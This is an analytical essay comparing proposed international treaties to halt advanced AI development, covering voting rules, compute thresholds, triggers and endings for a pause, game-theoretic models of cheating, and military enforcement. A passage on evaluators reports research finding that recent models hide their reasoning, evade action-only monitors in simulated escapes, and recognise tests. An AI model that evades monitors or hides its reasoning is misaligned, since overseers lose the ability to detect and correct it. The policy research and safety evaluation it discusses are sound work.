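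The ban on research is supposed to slow this down, but the technical body would revise thresholds because the ban might not be enough. One remedy would be to lower the thresholds automatically each year unless the Council agreed to keep them, so that a stalemate would tighten the agreement. The reductions might be unnecessary, and some harmless training would become illegal, but the two governments could agree to stop the reductions.

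### From a world agency to a coalition

MIRI's earlier design was quite different. In a talk in August 2025, Scher proposed an international body to monitor AI development and enforce the bans. The book version, posted online the next month as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets up such a body, the International Superintelligence Agency. Every Party has one vote in its conference, which meets at least once a year. An Executive Council of fifteen members, none with a veto, supervises a technical secretariat. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five of the seats, and the conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms, with seats spread across the world's regions.

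The Director-General in this version can also immediately lower a threshold for thirty days. The Council can make the change last by consensus or, if it has not reached consensus after 24 hours, by a majority of the members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change the limit worldwide, even if the United States and China both voted against it.

| | Book version, September 2025 | MIRI agreement, November 2025 |
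|---|---|---|
| Members of the Executive Council | 15, of which 10 elected | The United States and China, with others possible later |
| Ordinary Council decisions | Majority | Consensus |
| Keeping an emergency limit after 30 days | Majority, if 24 hours bring no consensus | Approval by every member |
| Exceptions to the training limits | Two-thirds of the Council | Technical body decides, subject to any member's veto |
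| Training between the two thresholds | Agency approves; 30 days of silence count as approval unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Information about declared training runs | Agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation | Technical body shares it with the United States and China |
| Regular budget | All Parties contribute, on a scale based on the UN's | Council members contribute |

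Scher and colleagues say that decision-making power in the newer text reflects geopolitical realities, and that an agreement is easier to change when fewer governments have to consent. Abecassis, one of the four authors, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The strongest members of such a coalition usually run the war, and nobody expects every ally to have an equal vote.

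The November text is probably more acceptable to Washington and Beijing, since neither would willingly let six other countries decide how much computation its companies may use. But the book version has a better procedure for making decisions. Its majority rule avoids most deadlocks, and its 30-day deadline would have spared the Brazilian universities in the earlier example some of their uncertainty, although the agency can extend the deadline repeatedly. The book version also keeps information about a lawful training run from the developer's foreign competitors. The November text gives both the power and the information to two rival governments, and other states have to rely on their good faith.

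### Assemblies, agencies and a commission

The remaining texts contain less detail about voting. Under the compute-cap treaty, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, member states meet in Geneva each year to review the threshold. Annual meetings could probably keep up with steady progress in algorithms if the delegates agreed each time, but they have no equivalent of the Director-General's emergency power.

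Aguirre's Keep the Future Human gives more of the work to an international agency. The agency would agree on limits with the signatories, and those limits would then have legal force in each country. It could lower a limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise one if that seemed safe. Aguirre suggests a standard for raising limits at about the level of provable guarantees. Chips would report their use directly to the agency as well as to their original custodian, so the agency could learn that somebody had exceeded a new limit without waiting for a government's report.

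*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024) suggests a council for political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor them, a joint laboratory and a separate mechanism for settling disputes. Separate adjudication would be an advantage over the MIRI agreement, where the Council both makes policy and rules on complaints, including those against its own members.

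*A Narrow Path* proposes several international institutions in its second phase, including a joint laboratory called GUARD. It argues that countries should coordinate their response because a halt imposed by one state on the others would be risky.

The plan also raises the question of who should be able to switch off a model in an emergency. In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one reader noted that the authorities would call on the developer or the company supplying the computing power to shut the model down. Either would lose money by complying, so it might hesitate. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. This arrangement is sensible for companies, but a regulator that could be sued for billions might hesitate too.

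### Safety institutes as regulators

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on AI safety institutes, which several governments have already created. Scholefield and colleagues would have an international network of these institutes order any pause and oversee the audits that developers must accept above the treaty's compute threshold. A mistaken threshold would do less damage than in the MIRI agreement, because a developer who crossed it would face tests and paperwork but could keep training in the meantime.

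There is a good argument for using public institutes. Developers know their own models best, but they have an interest in favourable results. Private auditors can test a model as an ordinary user would, but the most sensitive tests need access to its weights and perhaps to classified information. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who would reserve those tests for public bodies whose staff have security clearances.

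The same need for secrecy makes an international network hard to run. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. The American institute and a Chinese one would then each judge their own country's companies, even though both governments want their companies to win. Countries without an institute might rely on a regional one. A full treaty text would need a rule for cases where one institute finds a model dangerous and another, perhaps the only one with access to the weights, does not.

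China is a particular difficulty because, as of early 2025, it had no official national safety institute. Five organisations shared the functions that a single body performs in Britain or Japan. Because the treaty would require China's participation, the Chinese government would have to authorise one of these organisations, or a new body, to stop a Chinese laboratory.

The institutes have changed since Barten proposed the treaty. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute still tests leading models. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Korea AI Safety Institute have kept their names. The Singapore institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists a participant from the Korean institute and one from the China Academy of Information and Communications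 Technology, one of the five Chinese organisations, so there is still some technical contact between countries that the treaty would need.

Safety institutes mostly test models and advise governments. Most countries would have to pass a law before an institute could stop a company's training run. A minister who can rename an institute can usually also replace its director, perhaps just before an unwelcome finding. The treaty could reduce this risk by giving directors fixed terms and requiring institutes to publish their findings, but the institutes would still depend on governments that those findings might embarrass.

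### One laboratory exempt from the ban

Some proposals, including the MAGIC paper and Bilge's TAISC, allow one international laboratory to develop AI that is prohibited everywhere else. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil, in a related paper, reserve all training above 10²⁴ FLOP for the MAGIC laboratory. TAISC's laboratory would also study how to make AI safe. Cass-Beggs and colleagues classify AI by risk instead of compute. Low-risk systems would need no international regulation, and higher-risk ones would need a licence. Only a joint laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, and nobody could develop systems that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safeguards existed.

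Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts a plain-English treaty for such a project. The treaty's purpose is to build AGI jointly, so it is more a rival to the halt treaties than a version of them.

A joint laboratory could take its time because it would have no competitors. It could also attract good researchers whom the ban had put out of work, and governments would have a reason to join because members would share the results. One reader of *A Narrow Path* compared GUARD to a Manhattan Project combined with a ban on competitors, and thought companies might accept the plan more readily if GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions. That would probably please investors, but it would bring back some of the commercial pressure the laboratory is meant to avoid.

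Critics object that an exempt laboratory runs the same risk as the companies it replaces. How strong this objection is depends on why AI projects might go wrong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each large training run has a 1 per cent chance of producing an AI that nobody can control:

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of runs

Five companies each making two runs a year would make 100 runs in a decade, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. A single laboratory making one run a year would have a 10 per cent chance of a disaster over the same period, and a lower one if it was also more careful.

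The calculation assumes that disasters result from haste or bad luck, so fewer, more careful attempts are safer. Scher and colleagues think the problem is ignorance, which regulators and international bodies share with the companies. If they are right, the first sufficiently powerful model will be uncontrollable whoever trains it, and a joint laboratory only delays the disaster. On that view, an exemption makes sense only after researchers have solved the problem. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions, so their disagreement with the MAGIC paper is largely about timing.

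A joint laboratory would also be the only place with the most powerful AI. Whoever controlled the laboratory or stole the weights would have no rival, an advantage nobody would have under a complete halt.

### Two states over the rest

The MIRI agreement's vetoes protect the United States and China from each other but give everyone else little protection if the two act together. If both wanted a joint training run above the ceiling, the Director-General they had appointed could declare it safe and authorise it, and no other Party could veto the decision. The book version would require ten of the fifteen Council members to approve the same exception.

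The United States and China also receive more information than other Parties. Under Article XIII, officials from the Parties may learn which tests the technical body ran on a new model and get a summary of the results. No Party gains access to another's model without the owner's permission, which is a useful safeguard. But Article X gives the United States and China everything unfiltered, so a Brazilian university could have a right to less detail about its own model's test results than those two governments receive.

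Taiwan's position would be especially uncomfortable, since it makes most of the world's AI chips. It is outside the NPT but accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. Taiwan would then have no seat on the body inspecting its most valuable factories, while Beijing would have helped appoint that body's head and could veto its decisions.

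Scher and colleagues answer that the United States and China lead AI development and would dominate any agreement in practice. That is a good reason to require both countries' consent to the main terms, but a much weaker reason to let only them vote on matters that chiefly affect other countries, such as inspections in India or an exception for a European hospital. The Council could leave such decisions to a wider group without weakening either country's veto over the thresholds. Article III already allows the Council to delegate authority to the technical body, though not to other Parties.

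### Racing and the concentration of power

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would create powers a government could abuse, since it concentrates AI hardware in fewer places and has officials monitor training runs and track researchers. The register of chips would be very useful to a government that wanted to control all the large-scale computing in its country.

They reply that racing concentrates power more. If a company, perhaps in partnership with a government, builds a superintelligence that follows instructions, the few people in charge could gain unmatched economic and military power. A halt would prevent this and give countries time to set up institutions to govern such a system. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts some publications, so many of the agreement's powers would extend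 existing ones. They propose to limit abuse through multilateral control, narrowly defined authority and transparency.

The reply assumes a superintelligence that obeys its owners, whereas MIRI mainly argues that nobody currently knows how to build such a system. The two positions are compatible, since someone who expects an uncontrollable AI has reason to support a halt, and so does someone who expects a controllable one that makes a few people all-powerful. The reply does not persuade people who expect neither outcome and instead think AI will keep improving without any one developer getting far ahead, with several companies and countries checking one another. To them, ordinary commercial competition looks safer than decades of international monitoring.

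Even if one accepts the comparison, the proposed safeguards would work better in some countries than in others. An American researcher who thought an official had abused the interview programme could go to court or to a newspaper, but a Chinese researcher could do neither with much hope of success. The agreement also gives the other Parties no vote on how the Chinese government uses its new powers at home. Multilateral control would limit what the technical body does, but domestic agencies would do most of the tracking and impose all of the punishments.

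## What starts the halt and what ends it

The MIRI agreement, ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would halt dangerous AI development at different times. MIRI's halt starts on the day the agreement enters into force, whether or not anyone has found a dangerous model, and has no end date. *A Narrow Path* asks countries to pass its prohibitions immediately and aims to prevent superintelligence for at least twenty years, but the bans would not expire after that. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, governments agree now but stop training only if safety institutes later find that AI has come too close to escaping human control.

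### An if-then commitment

The conditional treaty extends the "if-then commitment", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers recommended in 2024. Whoever makes one promises to take a certain step if tests find a specified dangerous capability in an AI model. Under the treaty, states would make this promise to each other. One attraction is that governments would commit before they knew whose model would trigger the promised step.

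The institutes would have to decide when the condition for a halt had been met. Scholefield and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, which associates loss of control with nine capabilities. These include scheming, persuasion, hacking, AI development, situational awareness, and an AI's ability to copy itself and adapt. The treaty sets no threshold for any of them and leaves the institutes to judge which levels and combinations would meet the condition.

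Scholefield and colleagues also report the argument of a researcher named Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes may still be harmless. Answering questions about biology, for instance, is much easier than helping an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests to produce evidence that would persuade a sceptical minister, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help. This would make a trigger more convincing but slower, since a trial with human volunteers could easily take months. MIRI has the opposite worry, that a model may fail a test because the testers did not bring out what it can do.

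The two versions of the treaty also differ on what states must do next. Barten's original article requires each signatory to halt any potentially unsafe training within its borders, while the later paper requires states to pause development of only the model that the institutes found dangerous. If the institutes failed an American company's model, the first version would also stop a Chinese competitor a few months behind, whereas the second would let the competitor continue until its own model failed. The narrower duty is easier to defend in court, but it lets the race continue and penalises whoever is ahead.

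Neither version has a rule for ending a pause, though a developer could presumably submit a better safety case. Both cover only development, so a company could apparently keep using the model that caused the alarm.

### The case for waiting

Countries that sign a conditional treaty give up very little. When Barten proposed it in 2024, nothing would have had to stop, because in Barten's view existing AI was far below the level at which people might lose control of it. Even once a halt began, it would not cover single-purpose systems for tasks such as climate modelling or finding medicines. If the missing steps towards human-level AI take decades, an immediate halt would prevent decades of progress for little benefit.

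A conditional treaty may also be easier to agree on, because governments can sign it without agreeing about the danger. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared worrying about extinction from AI to worrying about the safety of jet engines in 1920. A government that shared this view could sign believing the condition would never be met, while one that shared MIRI's view could sign because it expected the condition to be met soon. Barten still did not want to delay the treaty itself, because another breakthrough like the transformer might bring human-level AI within a few months of training, too little time to negotiate.

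Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. *A Narrow Path* likewise says that nobody can currently tell how intelligent an advanced AI will be before it exists. Scher and colleagues conclude that the first clear sign of danger may come from a model that somebody has already trained, so governments would have to control the use of that model as well as the training of new ones. They add that chips will keep spreading in the meantime. They think that large secret government data centres probably did not exist in 2025, but that states may build some as they recognise the military importance of superintelligence.

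### "The Closing Window"

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments that decide later to restrain AI will still be able to. It assumes they would need a regime like the MIRI agreement, lists fifteen developments that could make such a regime unworkable, and grades each by how hard it would be to reverse.

| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new methods that need less training compute; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can survive and spread on its own |
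| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change, such as a war between the United States and China |
| Possible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept verification; lack of credible enforcement |

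Three of the four reversible developments are political, while all five in the top row are technical. This is a problem for a strategy of waiting until governments are willing to act, because political will can come and go, while an efficient algorithm stays known once published.

Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include a model that could cause a catastrophe directly, one that could substantially help to build such a model, and one that could be modified to do either. So an AI that is good enough at AI research counts even if it could not hurt anyone itself.

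Deleting such a model would not solve the problem, because its owner could not prove to a rival state that every copy was gone. The weights of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training creates many copies on different machines. A model that needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

Barnett also cites a wider range of estimates for algorithmic progress than the MIRI agreement uses. The compute needed for a given capability may fall threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the sixtyfold rate, the compute needed to train a model that was originally at MIRI's prohibition threshold would fall below the monitoring threshold in less than fourteen months, compared with just over four years at the threefold rate.

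The paper does not identify a last safe date, and Barnett argues that nobody can. No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model can advance AI research on its own. Barnett concludes that governments should act early. That follows if they want to keep the option of a strict halt, but the paper acknowledges that the argument has less force for a government that would be satisfied with liability rules or company reports. Waiting may build some political support, since job losses and misuse could turn the public against further development.

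Barnett recommends measures milder than an immediate halt. Governments would track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated and encourage small customers to rent computing power rather than buy hardware. They would also fund monitoring tools, exchange information with rival states and perhaps put permanent inspectors inside AI companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants. A conditional treaty could include all of these measures. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty already includes oversight of chip sales and data centres, so it would preserve some of the ability to act later. But it does nothing to slow algorithmic progress, and it relies on the institutes to stop a dangerous model before its developer finishes training it.

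### Could evaluators call the halt in time?

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an independent evaluation group, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

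Evaluations may be an unreliable trigger for a halt. Reassurance based on limited capabilities gets weaker with every new model, and the methods that should replace it might miss the change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Safety institutes with legal powers could demand far more, and METR's next reviews give some idea of what they might achieve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk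 from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a treaty had used that threshold as its trigger, METR could not have said whether the halt was sixteen weeks late or not yet due.

A treaty trigger also has to convince other governments. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Even the people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. If an American institute ordered a worldwide pause based on a similar report, China would have to shut down its own projects because of evidence it could not read. The institutes could share their evidence confidentially, but companies and governments would still worry that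 it would help competitors.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, which is close to the job the treaty gives it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concerns monitorability, or how well monitors can catch an AI system doing something wrong. Recent models more often solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to do so. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent ones more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

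These results do not show that capability tests have failed, because monitoring a model in use is a different task from measuring its capabilities. But an institute needs both to say how close AI is to escaping control, and testers might notice a model holding back in its written reasoning. Testing also carries some risk, and AISI has had an incident of its own in which a model did not behave as intended.

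These findings also show that evaluators can detect a bad trend early and publish it. But they cannot yet say with confidence whether a model has crossed a given threshold, so a treaty's effect depends heavily on what it requires when the evidence is unclear. If institutes must prove danger before a pause begins, the pause will probably begin late. Miotti and Wasil, who wrote the compute-cap treaty, would instead require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". With current methods, few developers of the most capable models could do that convincingly, so a conditional treaty with this rule would stop much of frontier development almost as soon as it took effect. In practice, it would be close to MIRI's halt, at least for the largest models.

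### Conditions for lifting the halt

The MIRI agreement is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions but leave the details open:

- a strong alignment research field that has successfully solved problems for years
- established agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
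- a cautious development project under global monitoring

Leaders might add progress on unemployment, concentration of power or the risk of war.

The first two conditions will be hard to meet during a halt. Researchers could build a record only on models that the agreement allows, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in far more capable systems, where people could not recover from a mistake. On that view, years of success on weak models would be incomplete evidence about strong ones. Better theory might fill the gap. Otherwise, somebody will eventually have to raise the limit without being sure it is safe, and the monitored project may be the least bad way to do that, because it could proceed in small steps and stop if something went wrong.

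Scher and colleagues want the agreement to allow for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short, and leaders can always end a long halt early. They argue that it would be irresponsible to rely on AI systems to shorten the wait by doing the alignment research. Early human-level AIs may be unable to solve the problem quickly and may also be misaligned, in which case people would have to get useful work out of systems they could not trust. More capable AIs would be dangerous to build. Scher and colleagues say the plan might still succeed with much more caution than companies show today.

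They also foresee a worse ending, in which leaders come to suspect that a secret project will build superintelligence despite the agreement. Leaders would then have to weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building it first.

In the last phase of *A Narrow Path*, scientists would develop a metrology of intelligence (reliable ways to measure it) and engineering methods that make AI safe by design. The conditional treaty already needs such measurements to tell reliably how close a system is to being dangerous.

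Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found no precedent in earlier arms-control and environmental treaties for specific criteria by which a treaty declares its purpose achieved and ends. Those treaties mainly cover what happens when a state wants to leave early. Finke assumes a compute limit that members raise in steps, and calls the test for each increase a relaxation condition. A good condition should reflect the real level of risk, be easy to verify, leave states enough sovereignty and have worked in other treaties. The table gives Finke's judgement of five candidate conditions.

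| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limit stays | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed time limit is easy to check, but AI developers could spend the last years of the halt preparing for a burst of training when it ends. If the end depends on incidents instead, someone who wants to prolong the halt could cause a few. The incident record of models in use also provides little evidence about stronger models.

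Progress in safety and preparedness is the best measure of risk, but a treaty would have to define it. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have relaxed its limit too early.

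Finke therefore recommends postponing the definition. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. These conditions would need the parties' acceptance. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

This gives negotiators a deadline, but it is risky because the halt ends unless the parties agree to extend it. A government that wanted to resume racing could refuse both the conditions and the extension and wait for the agreement to end. In the MIRI agreement, the restrictions stay in force when the United States and China disagree. That rule suits someone who thinks ending the halt too early would be far worse than ending it too late, though some governments might refuse to join without a guaranteed end.

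### Compute growth and the time to respond

A pause may also become easier to break the longer it lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. They agree that once the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering, both will stop improving AI for 36 months but continue safety research. Gan asks what happens if the follower secretly resumes work.

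follower's monthly progress = its own research + 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap

The second term represents knowledge that spreads from the leader. At first it supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress, but it shrinks as the gap closes. The follower therefore needs twelve months, twice its original lag, to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

During the pause the gap between the two countries stays the same, but each country's computing power doubles every six months. The follower's research would therefore go faster if it started later. A secret programme that began on the first day would catch up in 12 months, while one that began two years later would need only 5.7 months. The leader has to discover the programme and restart its own within that time.

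Gan combines this with a simple game. In the example, each country values a mutual pause at 2.5 and an open race at 1.0. A secret advance that the other side fails to answer in time is worth 3.2. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and both are back in the race. Cheating does not pay as long as

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

where p is the chance of timely discovery. This holds when p is at least 32 per cent, so monitoring does not have to be nearly perfect to deter. But a shorter catch-up time means that inspectors must search more intensively to have the same chance, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from the pause compared with a race, and neither will pay more than that for monitoring.

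| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Below the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, the two governments would no longer choose to continue the pause, even though the visible gap between them has not changed.

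Cooperation lasts until month 25.5 if the agreement also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research and inspectors verify that it does. This makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. Halving the cost of monitoring instead extends cooperation to month 31.8. The planned restart is then so close that a secret programme could not catch up before it, and the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation cannot begin.

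The outlook is worse for closely matched rivals. A follower with as much compute as the leader but six months behind in capability would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, which is too short for cooperation at the original monitoring cost. Finke puts China about seven months behind the United States. Gan also compares the result with Plan A, the July 2026 proposal for slower development, which would pause development at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. That five-year pause is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in the basic example.

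These dates should not be read as forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The game also treats overtaking a paused rival as decisive, although in the same simulation a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the final level of capability first. The underlying mechanism is more robust. While a follower's computing power keeps growing, a fixed gap in capability leaves less and less time to respond.

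The MIRI agreement could slow the fall in the follower's catch-up time by capping chip production, as Article VI permits. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stop falling if the follower's research capacity stopped growing. Faster growth would end cooperation sooner, at month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months. Registering chips or limiting training would not slow the fall, because the chips that a cheater would use would keep accumulating.

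MIRI would also need a stricter standard than deterrence. With a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, which is far too often if one secret superintelligence could end humanity. Keeping the chance of success down to 5 per cent at the start of the pause would take monitoring that costs about 6.7 in Gan's units, more than four times what either country would pay. Governments that feared extinction would presumably pay more, but that fear would also weaken Gan's deterrent, which is the other country's threat to restart its own programme. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with the simulation's, in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat is not credible. A government that believes racing is suicidal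 therefore needs another way to respond to cheating.

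## Violations, outsiders and the use of force

The MIRI agreement deals with cheating in two articles. Article XI sets out a complaints procedure that can end in sanctions or the loss of chips. Article XII permits "Protective Actions", which range from computer sabotage to military strikes on data centres.

### Following up a suspicion

Suppose Japan has satellite images and electricity records suggesting that another Party is hiding a data centre with 10,000 H100s. Under Article XI, Japan notifies that government and informs the Director-General and the Executive Council. The accused government must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If Japan is not satisfied, it can take the matter to the Council and ask for a challenge inspection. The Council shares any relevant information it has and may ask the technical body to gather documents and hold closed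 sessions with experts.

If the Council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring or tighter restrictions, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions. Article XI sets no deadline for a finding and does not specify which penalty fits which violation.

Scher and colleagues took the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation, and cut the time to five. They hope this is fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling before acting alone. But in five days the hidden data centre could do four times the training that the agreement allows, and one with 100,000 H100s could do 43 times as much. Even 43 times the limit is not far above what the best open-weight models of late 2026 probably used, so the cheater would most likely end up with a model similar to ones that people already have. A cheater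 with much better algorithms could produce a more capable model, and a state that had ignored the research ban might well have such algorithms.

### What Article XII allows

Article XII applies when there is credible evidence that a government or private group, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the main articles, or is about to. Any Party may then act without asking the Council first. The article's examples are launching cyberattacks on AI development, seizing chip clusters, physically disabling particular facilities, and taking military action to destroy AI hardware.

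Force is meant to be a last resort. Except in an emergency, a government should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and it must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not use the action as a pretext for changing a regime or taking territory or resources. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. The Council then reviews the action and can penalise abuse under Article XI.

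Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats unspoken. They made theirs explicit because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what to expect and written rules can restrain abuse. They cite three uses of force or sabotage as precedents. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian enrichment centrifuges in 2010. The Desert Fox bombing campaign of 1998 followed Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues say that all their precedents show governments can take such measures, but don't show that the measures will work.

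Iraq also shows that "credible evidence" can be wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded over weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist. A mistake about AI would be harder to expose, because nobody could easily tell from a bombed data centre what its chips had been computing.

The trigger is also wider than it looks, because Article II presumes that an unauthorised training run above the limits aims at superintelligence. A company's oversized medical model could therefore technically qualify as a target. Proportionality should rule out an air strike on it, but the government taking action judges this first and the Council checks that judgement afterwards.

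Article V concentrates chips in declared facilities, which makes strikes easier. Scher and colleagues consider this an advantage because it strengthens deterrence. A state that joins therefore gives the United States and China a list of possible targets. The agreement does not require these facilities to be far from cities, partly because the drafters think data centres can probably be shut down without much collateral damage.

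Parties also promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocative, and not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. A rough precedent is the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus, which gave Britain, Greece and Turkey each the right to act alone to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey invoked the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there. The promise in the MIRI draft covers only actions that meet Article XII's requirements, and a government that has just lost a data centre to such an action will probably decide that it did not meet them. The clause may do more to restrain that government's allies, by giving them an excuse to stay out.

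### Self-defence before an attack

Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive action. But Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids the threat or use of force against other states, and the exception for self-defence in Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", which does not describe a training run, even one that breaks a treaty.

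Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also defend itself against an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test comes from correspondence over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. It requires the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Other lawyers think Article 51 replaced this looser rule.

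Support for striking at threats that are not imminent is much weaker. In 2004 a high-level panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted self-defence against an imminent attack, but said that a state worried about a later attack should take its evidence to the Security Council. When Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building a nuclear weapon, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter.

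Article XII would need a rule broader than any of these. It applies when somebody is about to start dangerous AI work, whereas the *Caroline* test requires an imminent attack, which could come months later. If the danger is an AI that escapes its developers' control, there may never be an attack by a state. The best counter-argument is that nobody could defend themselves against a superintelligence once it existed, so the last chance to act comes earlier than it does with ordinary weapons. This argument is serious if its premise is true. But governments have often been sincerely wrong about distant threats, and a rule that let each of them act on its own forecast would permit many wars.

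The legal case for force is somewhat better against Parties, because they accepted Article XII when they joined. But lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent in advance to force that it later opposes, and the Charter overrides treaties that conflict with it. States outside the agreement have not consented at all, so the clearest lawful route against them is a Security Council resolution, which needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. The United States and China hold two of those vetoes, so their coalition would be unusually well placed to get a resolution passed. The MIRI agreement lists an appeal to the Security Council only as one of the things to try before using force. A later draft could require the Council's approval for strikes on outsiders, at least when there is time to ask.

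### When the suspect has a veto

The complaints procedure depends on the Executive Council, which acts by consensus and initially has only two members. If one of them is suspected of a violation, it can block nearly every step.

| Step | Who decides | Could an accused Council member block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a concern | Any Party | No |
| Explanation within five days | The accused state | It could give an empty one |
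| Challenge inspection | The Council | Yes |
| Finding of a violation | The Council | Yes |
| Extra monitoring, loss of hardware, call for sanctions | The Council | Yes |
| Protective Action | Any Party, acting alone | No |
| Review of a Protective Action | The Council | Yes |

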